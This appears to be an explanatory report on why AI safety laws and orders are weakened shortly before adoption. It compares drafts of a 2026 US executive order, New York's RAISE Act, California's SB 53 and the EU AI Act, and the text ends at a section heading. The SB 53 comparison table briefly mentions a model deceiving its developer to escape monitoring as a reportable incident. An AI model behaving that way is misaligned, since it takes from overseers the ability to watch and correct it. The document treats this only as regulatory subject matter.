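# Why AI safety rules get weakened at the last minute and what survives

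## How AI rules are made and where late changes happen

AI safety rules are the laws, government orders and company policies that set out what developers of powerful AI systems must do to avoid serious harm, or what they must tell others about it. These rules are often weakened shortly before they are adopted. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a small example from the United States. On Wednesday 20 May 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Donald Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. The order would have set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most capable AI models before their release. The White House cancelled the ceremony roughly three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their flights.

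David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that the order might get in the way of that lead. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical text. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, points out that developers could now give the government early access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft.

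Late weakening means cutting a rule's requirements, coverage or enforcement after the main text has settled and close to the final decision. The drop from 90 days to 30 is a mild example, because participation was voluntary for developers under both versions. The final gate is the last point at which someone can change or stop a rule, in this case the president's signature. Competitive pressure means the argument that a rule will make a country or company fall behind its rivals, and the lobbying that uses this argument. Trump made this argument publicly, but it may not have been the only reason. One of Axios' unnamed sources said Trump "just hates regulation", and another questioned why the Treasury would lead on software security.

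A provision survives adoption if it is still binding in the text that becomes law, and it survives afterwards if it was still binding when last checked. A reporting duty that passes the legislature intact but is repealed two years later has survived adoption only.

### What there is to cut

Much of the argument over a rule concerns whom it covers. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Laws more often use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, measured in operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has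 used more than 10^25 operations. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, considers the Act's bar for that category too high. Raising a compute threshold can exempt a company from all of a law's duties even when the duties themselves stay the same.

The AI Act calls the wider class "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. One example is a language model that drafts letters, writes code and answers a bank's customers. A general-purpose model may be small, cheap and far less capable than frontier models.

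The duties come in two main kinds. A prevention duty obliges a company to avoid or reduce a harm. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, had one when the legislature passed it in 2025. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the act's ban on deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A disclosure duty obliges a company to publish or report something, and the same act requires developers to disclose the steps they have taken against severe risks. A developer that truthfully describes weak precautions has met a disclosure duty but may well have broken a prevention duty. Industry lobbyists asked Governor Kathy Hochul to remove the ban on unsafe deployment, and she agreed, but the disclosure duty stayed in the act.

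Under preemption, the law of a higher level of government overrides state or local law. If Congress passed a statute reserving AI safety regulation to the federal government, New York's disclosure duty could lapse without a vote by the state legislature.

### Four routes and their final gates

An EU law starts as a proposal from the European Commission. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each work out a position on it. According to the European Parliament, both must approve an identical text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024, and only 118 of that term's 415 legislative files were concluded without one. The rapporteur, Parliament's lead member on the file,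 heads its team, and the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the emerging compromise.

In practice, the closing trilogue is the last stage at which an EU law is likely to change substantially. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out that each institution must still approve what its negotiators agreed, and members of Parliament can table amendments at that stage. But a single successful amendment sends the text back for renegotiation with the Council, and a parliament that does this often will find the Council harder to deal with next time. The EU's General Court observed in 2018 that the institutions adopt most trilogue deals without substantial amendment. The AI Act reached its closing trilogue in December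 2023.

A California bill passes through one or more subject committees, an appropriations committee and a floor vote in one house of the legislature, then repeats the process in the other. The appropriations committees weigh costs and place bills that meet a cost threshold on the "suspense file", a holding list. The California Budget & Policy Center gives the threshold as $150,000 in the Assembly and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate, depending on the fund, which is low enough that hundreds of bills are held. Twice a year, each committee rapidly reads out which bills will go forward, often with amendments, and which are stopped for the year. In May 2026 the Senate committee stopped 90 of 332 bills and the Assembly committee 169 of 637, and CalMatters (2026) reports that lawmakers had made the decisions in secret beforehand. According to CalMatters (2025), only lobbyists, lawmakers,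 a few staff and the governor's policy team will know why most of the stopped bills failed.

A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who has 12 or 30 days, depending on the time of year, to sign or veto it. If the governor does neither, the bill becomes law, as the California Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)* explains. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto but almost never do, so the governor's decision is effectively final. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an ambitious bill on frontier models, in 2024. A governor who wants a different text has to say so while the legislature can still amend the bill, so the second suspense hearing, late in the session, is also worth watching.

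After both houses pass a bill, New York's governor can negotiate changes to it as a condition of signing. The legislature then enacts these changes, called chapter amendments, through a second bill. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), by the civic group Reinvent Albany, gives an invented example. The legislature votes to lower a limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but would look bad vetoing it, so he or she signs it on the understanding that legislators will later set the limit at $12,000. The governor, the two legislative leaders, the bill's sponsors and their staffs settle such deals in private. The legislators' promise is informal and has no legal force. Outsiders first see the exact wording when the second bill appears, and most such bills pass between January and March.

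Late changes to bills are routine in New York. *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (New York Focus, 2025) reports that Governor Hochul vetoed or negotiated amendments to 228 of the 856 bills that passed that year. Legislators do not override vetoes, even of bills they passed unanimously. The governor's signature is the last step, and the negotiations before it decide what the law contains.

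A US executive order does not go to a vote. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction written for the Congressional Research Service, describes the customary process. An agency or a White House official writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other agencies, commonly for three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality, and the White House staff secretary confirms that the relevant offices support it before it reaches the president. A 1962 order sets out the formal steps, but skipping them has no legal consequence, and presidents have issued important orders without them. The president's signature is the last step, but the same president or any later one can revoke the order.

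### Why the last stage favours those who want less

On each of these routes, fewer people have a say as the decision gets closer. Anyone can comment at a committee hearing in Sacramento, but one person decides whether to veto a bill. Access to that person can outweigh months of drafting. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks attended official briefings on the testing order in the week of the planned signing and reportedly indicated no opposition there. He then told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in all but name. The draft already contained a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, which the drafters could have pointed to if the objection had come up in the briefings. On the morning of the ceremony, they had only a few hours to respond and were not part of the conversation.

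Deadlines make this worse, and how much worse depends on what happens if time runs out. If Parliament and Council fail to agree, there is no EU law. An unsigned executive order is only a draft. In New York, the governor has 30 days to act on a bill still waiting at the end of the year, and a bill left unsigned is vetoed (City & State, 2024). In California, a bill becomes law if the governor does nothing, which is one small reason to prefer California's process. In the other cases, opponents can block a rule by waiting, so its supporters have to get an agreement before the deadline.

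Keeping drafts confidential adds to the imbalance, because the people who would defend a provision cannot object to a cut they have not seen. When Trump signed the June order, the Associated Press could not immediately tell how far it differed from the May version (*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). A leaked draft made the comparison possible. In Brussels, the four-column document circulates among the negotiators. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, has said that timing is key because citizens who get a document late can no longer influence the result. Negotiators do need some privacy to try out concessions they would never offer in public. The Ombudsman accepted this and proposed publishing the four-column documents as soon as possible after the talks end, but publication at that point does little to help anyone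 trying to save a provision.

One person's power to block the whole bill probably matters most. Suppose a bill contains a prevention duty and a disclosure duty. Its sponsors want both and can't accept ending up with no law, while the governor would be content with disclosure alone and could also live with no law. If the sponsors have to choose between half the bill and none of it, they will give up the prevention duty, even though majorities in both houses voted for it. Whoever minds failure least can therefore set the terms. Hochul opened the RAISE Act talks with a text nearly identical to SB 53, California's weaker law of the same year, and at first treated it as her best offer, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

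This reasoning holds only when doing nothing leaves no rule in place. Once a rule is in force, the same obstacles protect it, because anyone who wants to weaken it must now get others to agree. In New York, this is briefly true even of a bill the governor has just bargained down. The original text is the law from the signing until a second bill, called a chapter amendment, makes the agreed changes. Legislators could in theory keep the original by breaking their word, but Reinvent Albany knows of no chapter amendment that anyone has stopped or vetoed. Legislators who broke their word would have to face the same governor over the next year's bills and budget.

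A late cut to an AI rule does not by itself show that competitive pressure caused it. California's appropriations committees block about a quarter of the bills on their suspense files, and most of those bills have nothing to do with AI. New York Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments in 2025 also shrank a planned expansion of the state's prison oversight commission. Some AI rules would lose provisions under these procedures even if no company had ever raised competition with China, so evidence about the particular case is needed to tell whether competitive pressure or ordinary procedure caused a cut.

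### Late changes that repair or add

Some late changes are improvements, and drafters who treat every late edit as an attack will end up defending mistakes. Bills pass with references to the wrong section of law, or with demands that an agency cannot carry out, and a chapter amendment fixes such faults faster than new legislation would. If they are left in place, a court can strike down the badly drafted law, and the whole effort fails.

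Late negotiations can also add protections. Governor Hochul's opening text for the RAISE Act gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders shortened the deadline to 72 hours and extended the requirement to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. They also secured a new state office to oversee AI, and wording that requires developers to describe in "detail" how they will "handle" risks, rather than how they would "approach" them, as in the governor's text. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, called the result the strongest law in the country.

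The legislators got more than the governor had offered on each of those points, but less than the bill they had passed in June. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the use of computing cost, rather than revenue, to decide which developers the law covers. The computing-cost test would have covered well-funded developers with little income. They recovered the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, but not the duty to report a threat that a company believes to be imminent. The RAISE Act can therefore be accurately described as a gain or a loss for the legislators, depending on which earlier text the writer compares it with.

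## Comparing drafts to see what was weakened

People who say lawmakers weakened a rule usually point to one or two memorable changes, such as a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They may well be right, but other changes may have made the same rule stronger.

The first step in checking whether a rule was weakened late is to choose a baseline draft to compare with the final text. This should be the last complete draft before the closing negotiations. Comparing against an older draft would also pick up changes from ordinary committee work, and a newer draft may already include some of the late cuts.

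Next, match the clauses by what they do, because names and numbering change. In California's SB 53 the "safety and security protocol" became a "frontier AI framework", so a search of the final law for the old term would wrongly suggest that the duty had disappeared. Then give each change a code for what it alters:

- Scope: which models, risks or people the rule reaches.
- Trigger: what has to happen before a duty applies.
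- Who must act: which companies or officials carry the duty.
- Strength of the duty: whether someone must do a thing, may do it, or no longer has to.
- Disclosure: what a company has to reveal, in how much detail and to whom.
- Consequence: what follows a breach.

It's best to compare the drafts before asking who requested each change and when, because someone who starts with a suspect will tend to attribute every edit to that suspect.

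### How SB 53 grew and then shrank

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good worked example because legislative staff published a list of the cuts. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, a few months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's more demanding SB 1047. The version the Senate passed in May included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

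In June, experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto published a report on regulating frontier models, with the motto "trust but verify". Wiener then added the transparency duties, which would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents. He announced the change on 9 July in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, where he called the bill "a work in progress".

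A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill further. Its staff analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), prints the amendments line by line. They added yearly independent audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives in danger, and a scale of fines where the bill had left the amounts blank. They also lowered the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. One amendment weakened the bill by exempting developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported the committee's vote that day.

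The bill then went onto the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file and came off it on 29 August with amendments. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, these amendments removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. On 5 September Wiener accepted further amendments on the Assembly floor, which were so extensive that the bill had to return to the privacy committee. For the second hearing, the committee's staff wrote a new analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, which lists thirteen ways the bill had become narrower.

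LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists the votes. The Senate passed the early version 37 to 0 on 28 May. The privacy committee approved the amended bill 12 to 1 on 11 September, the Assembly passed it 59 to 7 the next day, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on 13 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

### The July text beside the law

The text the privacy committee approved on 16 July is the best baseline for measuring late weakening, because it was the last complete version before the suspense file. The table compares it with the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

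| Provision | July text | Law as signed | Code | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Strength of the duty | Cut |
| Developers with full duties | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, counting affiliates | Who must act | Cut |
| Developers with a frontier model but revenue of $100 million or less | No duties | Basic report on each model, incident reports | Who must act | Addition |
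| Models covered | A covered developer's foundation models, large or small | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Scope | Cut |
| Updating the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides | Who must act | Cut |
| Theft of a model, or tampering with it | Report every case | Report if death or injury results | Trigger | Cut |
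| Model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside tests | Report every case | Report if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Trigger | Cut |
| Model first reaches a danger threshold | Report | No report | Trigger | Cut |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Publish | Send a confidential summary to the state | Disclosure | Cut |
| Safety framework | Describe in "specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic | Disclosure | Cut |
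| Review of the framework | No fixed schedule | At least yearly | Strength of the duty | Addition |
| Top fine for a repeated, knowing and dangerous breach | $10 million | $1 million | Consequence | Cut |
| Top fine for a minor, unknowing breach | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first one | $1 million, with no time to fix it | Consequence | Increase |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Employees in safety roles | Scope | Cut |

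One item on the staff's list fits none of the six codes. The law overrides city and county rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. This provision limits other lawmakers rather than changing what a company must do, so it deserves its own entry.

Comparing the texts side by side also reveals cuts that the list omits or describes only vaguely. The July text required a report the first time a model reached a danger threshold set by its developer, and the list omits the removal of this requirement. The list includes the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors, but not for employees outside safety roles, who lost it too.

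The staff also mention "narrowing and refining various definitions". One of these edits narrowed which cyberattacks count. The July version treated the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability. The law counts only attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that helps a human hacker shut down a hospital network therefore seems to fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, even if many patients die.

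The main duties remained in the final law. Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and if they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Any developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The bans on materially false statements about catastrophic risk and on retaliating against whistleblowers also stayed, in narrower form. CalCompute stayed too, but that section takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

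### How the verdict moves with the baseline

The final bill required less than the July version but more than the version the Senate passed in May, which had no duty to publish a framework or report incidents.

In the same week that the Assembly committee's analysts listed thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reported to senators that the amendments of 5 September "enact" the transparency act. Both descriptions are accurate. Senators had last voted on the bill in May, so all of its transparency rules were new to them. This may be why a bill that nobody had opposed in May drew eight votes against it in September.

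The result changes again if the baseline is the 8 July draft, in which Wiener first added the transparency duties. That draft did not require audits, so their absence from the final text counts as no change. It left the fines blank, so the $1 million maximum counts as a gain. It also had no revenue threshold, so the final $500 million threshold is a bigger cut than it seems from the 16 July draft.

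The whistleblower protections shrank no matter which of these drafts is the baseline, because the early versions already covered contractors. A single verdict on the whole bill would hide this.

Much of the public disagreement about SB 53 was also about what to compare it with. At the September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener compared the bill with the voluntary promises AI companies had already made. He called it "very light touch" but "impactful", and argued that startups should not have the same obligations as Google or Meta. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said it would be the first law to hold companies to those promises. He also pointed out that the last amendments had added requirements for smaller developers.

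Critics compared the law with an earlier version that required audits. Transformer judged that without audits the enforcement was "more 'trust' than 'verify'", since catching a company that broke its own framework would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. This is the more serious criticism, and the defence does not really answer it. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for ignoring its framework, but first has to find out about the violation, and the audits would have provided that information every year.

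### Weighing the changes

The count of thirteen narrowings means little by itself, because some edits only clarify. The law excludes harm from a model used with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, but the definition of catastrophic risk already required a material contribution, so the exclusion removes almost nothing. Apparent gains need the same scrutiny. The law adds the words "comply with" to the duty to write and publish a framework. The new words probably make an existing duty explicit rather than create one, because the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had said in July that companies would have to follow their own protocols.

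A short edit can matter more than a long one. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model themselves. The July text required developers to report any theft of weights. The September amendments added seven words, "that results in death or bodily injury". Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another co-sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that a person with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which studies existential risks, called such a theft "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities. Under the law, if a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft itself until somebody was hurt or killed.

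The higher revenue threshold may have had less effect, although it looks more dramatic. The Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the law covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Few others could have afforded to train a model above the compute threshold in 2025, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A well-funded startup with little revenue still could, and it would now face only the lighter duties. A developer with revenue below $500 million also faces no fine under the act for neglecting those duties, because the penalty clause names only large developers.

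The maximum fine fell from $10 million in the July text to $1 million in the law, but the higher limit applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger and had done so before. For a first breach of that kind, the July limit was also $1 million. A company that published a report late by mistake faced at most $10,000, and nothing if it fixed a first lapse within 30 days. The law has a single limit of $1 million and ties the fine to severity, so a late report should still cost far less. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups nevertheless complained of "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error".

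Drafts also contain demands that their authors expect to trade away, and losing one of those is not the same as losing a settled position. The audits may have been such a demand, since they stayed in the bill for only about six weeks, would not have started until 2030, and were dropped without losing the sponsors' support for the bill. But the July analysis argued for audits at length and compared unaudited companies to students grading their own exams. The amendment specified what expertise an audit team needed and which documents it could see, and Newsom's experts had also recommended outside assessment. It seems to me that the sponsors were probably not bluffing and wanted the audits, but cared more about getting a law.

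Press accounts also need checking against the drafts. The Public Press listed the right to redact trade secrets among the ways lawmakers had weakened the bill. That right is a gap in the law, and arguably a bad one, but the July text already included it. The outlet also reported that the change from 100 casualties to 50 came in September, but the committee made it in July.

### What happened to the whistleblower protections

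The July text protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members along with ordinary staff. The law protects "covered employees", who are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that an outside specialist hired to test a company's models for dangers no longer qualifies.

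San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that two groups that had backed an early draft, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, regretted the change. Encode's Sunny Gandhi defended it, arguing that if too many people qualify, more of them will use the protection unfairly, and that AI companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

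The same article reported that the law generally protects employees only once harm has occurred. The law's text does not support this. A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable one. The employee is protected even if nobody has been hurt and the warning never comes true. The employee may also report any breach of the act. The article appears to treat the law's list of critical safety incidents as a list of what people may report, but in this chapter the list defines whose job qualifies.

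A danger that might kill 30 people would still fall below the threshold for protection, unless the company had also broken the act or the property damage could exceed $1 billion. Employees outside safety roles keep California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. A sales engineer would therefore be protected for reporting that a company had ignored its published framework, but neither law would cover a report of a grave danger that broke no rule. The protections became broader in one respect, because they now apply at every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

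### Who asked for the cuts

The timing strongly suggests that industry pressure led to the removal of the audits, but the appropriations committee was deciding on about 260 other bills at the same time. On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking for an easier way to comply. Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz backed new political funds to fight AI regulation that month, and the audits were removed on 29 August. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* made the connection to industry in its headline.

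A better test is to compare what companies asked for with what they got. OpenAI wanted California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The law allows something similar only for incident reporting, and only if the developer follows federal standards that the state judges to be at least roughly as strict as its own.

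In their joint letter, the trade groups thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that companies must publish. They also objected to the whistleblower chapter, which stayed in the bill in a narrower form. On other points the bill moved against them. They opposed exempting developers by size, arguing that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build dangerous models, but the revenue threshold went up. They asked for 60 days to correct violations, but the law dropped even the 30 days that the July text had allowed for minor ones. The trade groups remained opposed unless Wiener amended the bill further.

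Some participants have described the talks in general terms. Billen told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said that technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part, that Anthropic gave technical assistance, and that Wiener held discussions with the trade group TechNet. Anthropic later supported the bill publicly. In its letter to the legislature, it reversed the usual argument about competition, saying that without a legal requirement, rivalry could push companies to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

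Nobody has said publicly who proposed most of the individual edits. When the San Francisco Public Press asked, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". The outlet then requested legislative records and received letters that organisations had sent to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The whistleblower provisions are a partial exception, because Gandhi said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that disclosures could do to them. It is still unknown who asked for the changes to the audits, the revenue threshold and the confidential risk assessments, so a comparison of the drafts should leave the requester blank for those edits.

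## Closed final talks and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

It is easier to tell who asked for what in the EU AI Act than in SB 53, because France, Germany and Italy put their demands in writing less than three weeks before the closing trilogue of December 2023. They wanted companies that make general-purpose AI models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The Act included codes, but it also put binding duties on those companies and let the Commission fine them.

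### From no rules to rules for every model

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, for example in law enforcement, and left most almost unregulated. It expected suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies that built on them. The legal commentary *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission had in mind mostly narrow models built for one task, such as classifying images.

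Some governments saw the gap before ChatGPT existed. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency early in the talks, proposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. France held the presidency in May 2022 and proposed including it, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Eighteen months later, France led the opposition to such rules. The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission, and providers could avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms of use.

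Parliament took longer, so it could take ChatGPT into account. Its position of 14 June 2023 covered every "foundation model", the usual name at the time for a general-purpose model. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to involve independent experts and document any risk they could not remove. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

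### The October outline and the November deadlock

The trilogues began on the day of Parliament's vote. By October the negotiators were discussing tiers, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes regular outside vetting and independent audits as options for the top tier. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) recounts that a deal on tiers seemed close after the trilogue of 24 October, and that Parliament had given up the idea of one set of rules for all foundation models.

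In *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), a note dated 24 November, the Spanish presidency told governments that the October meeting had produced no agreement on foundation models. Negotiators had an outline but no text after that meeting, though some press reports later treated the tiers as already agreed.

On 5 November, Spain circulated a text that would require every provider to document its model and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits.

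On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy objected in a Council working group to regulating foundation models at all. The next day, Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain no longer had a clear negotiating mandate, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that when he left the room he would have given the Act a 10% chance at most. By the following Wednesday he thought the odds were even again, he told the privacy professionals' association IAPP for its article *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

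### What the three governments asked for

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper (an informal document governments use to float a position) from Italy, France and Germany, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, which lists details such as a model's size, intended uses, known limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. An AI governance body could check the cards, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

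The three governments wanted no sanctions during an observation period of unstated length. They would allow sanctions only after an impact assessment, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the breaches. They also rejected the two tiers. Their paper contained no legal duty to reduce a model's risks or to report serious incidents.

### Two compromise texts in ten days

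The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It kept two tiers, but the most powerful models would face only a non-binding code on top of the basic duties. Kohn and van Neerven noted that it mentioned no sanctions. Members of Parliament discussed it with Council and Commission officials two days later but did not accept it.

On 27 November Parliament's negotiators said they would accept a code if binding duties came with it, including cybersecurity and testing for models that posed systemic risks. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

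A day later Spain sent the other governments a draft that went beyond codes. Spain's covering note, also titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), described the draft as containing "only very limited obligations". Yet the draft required providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against attackers. A company could show compliance by following an approved code, but if it refused the code, it had to prove compliance some other way. The Commission could require a company to withdraw a dangerous model and could impose fines, although the draft gave the maximum only as "[X]%" of turnover.

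The binding duties had therefore returned to the Council's own text before the final trilogue opened. The member states' ambassadors gave Spain a revised mandate at meetings on 29 November and 1 December. Spain may have been holding back a concession when it spoke to Parliament on 27 November, or other governments may have been more willing than the three objectors to accept duties. The published documents do not show which explanation is right.

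### The December marathon and the attempts to reopen the deal

The closing trilogue began on 6 December and took more than 37 hours of negotiation. Negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models by early 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. They spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition and reached a deal on 8 December.

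France kept pressing for changes while officials turned the political agreement into legal text. The text leaked on 22 January 2024 as an 892-page comparison table and a 258-page consolidated version, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online*. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, presented the final version two days later. IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws* reports that most governments complained they had not had time to analyse it.

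According to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), France gave way on its two remaining objections, that the copyright disclosures were too broad and that the computing threshold for systemic risk was too low. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. A source told Agence Europe for *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* that there had been few last-minute changes.

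France could not have stopped the Act alone, because blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. Any reopened text would have needed Parliament's agreement again, and European elections were due in June.

### The positions beside the adopted text

The 28 November draft was the last full Council text on general-purpose models before the closing talks, so it is the best baseline for seeing what those talks changed. The table places it between the non-paper and the Act.

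| Element | Three governments' non-paper | Council draft, 28 November | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, one tier | All general-purpose models, two tiers | All general-purpose models, two tiers |
| Presumed to pose systemic risk | No such category | Over 10^26 operations in training, or 10,000 business users in the EU | Over 10^25 operations in training |
| Testing | Results on the model card | Evaluation of every model | Evaluation and adversarial testing, systemic-risk models only |
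| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report, systemic-risk models only | Report, systemic-risk models only |
| Open-source models | No special treatment | Exemption under discussion | Exempt from documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |
| Fines | None at first | Percentage left blank, one-year delay in brackets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with none in the first year |

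In the closing talks, negotiators strengthened the rules in one respect and weakened them in others. They lowered the threshold tenfold, which brought more models into the strict tier. But they also dropped the requirement that developers evaluate ordinary models, and a model with many business users no longer entered the strict tier automatically. The Commission can still place such a model there by a separate decision.

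Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into explaining how to build a weapon. The Act requires developers to do this and document it. Parliament's June text required them to bring in independent experts, and Spain's 5 November draft included audits, but the Act contains neither provision.

Open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, received a limited exemption. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). Open models in the systemic-risk tier get no exemption.

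### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The 10^25 threshold seems to have been a compromise. In the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), the Belgian presidency told governments that it was higher than Parliament had first wanted and lower than the Council's 10^26. Chun and colleagues put the lower figure at 10^24. They attribute the higher one to the Commission, but the Council's own account of its mandate is better evidence. On a logarithmic scale, 10^25 is exactly halfway between 10^24 and 10^26.

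The number had little scientific basis. A prominent research paper of July 2023 had offered 10^26 as an example of a simple cut-off for potentially dangerous models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* objects that nobody had shown how the Act's lower figure related to dangerous capabilities. It also argues that any such threshold will become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to achieve more with less computation. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could one day be more capable than an older one trained with twice as many, yet the presumption would not cover it.

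The Act deals with part of this problem by only presuming that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. The company can argue that its model does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission must also update the threshold when changes in technology require it. The presumption and its 10^25 threshold were still in the law as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments, according to *Article 51* from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk.

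### What the three governments won and lost

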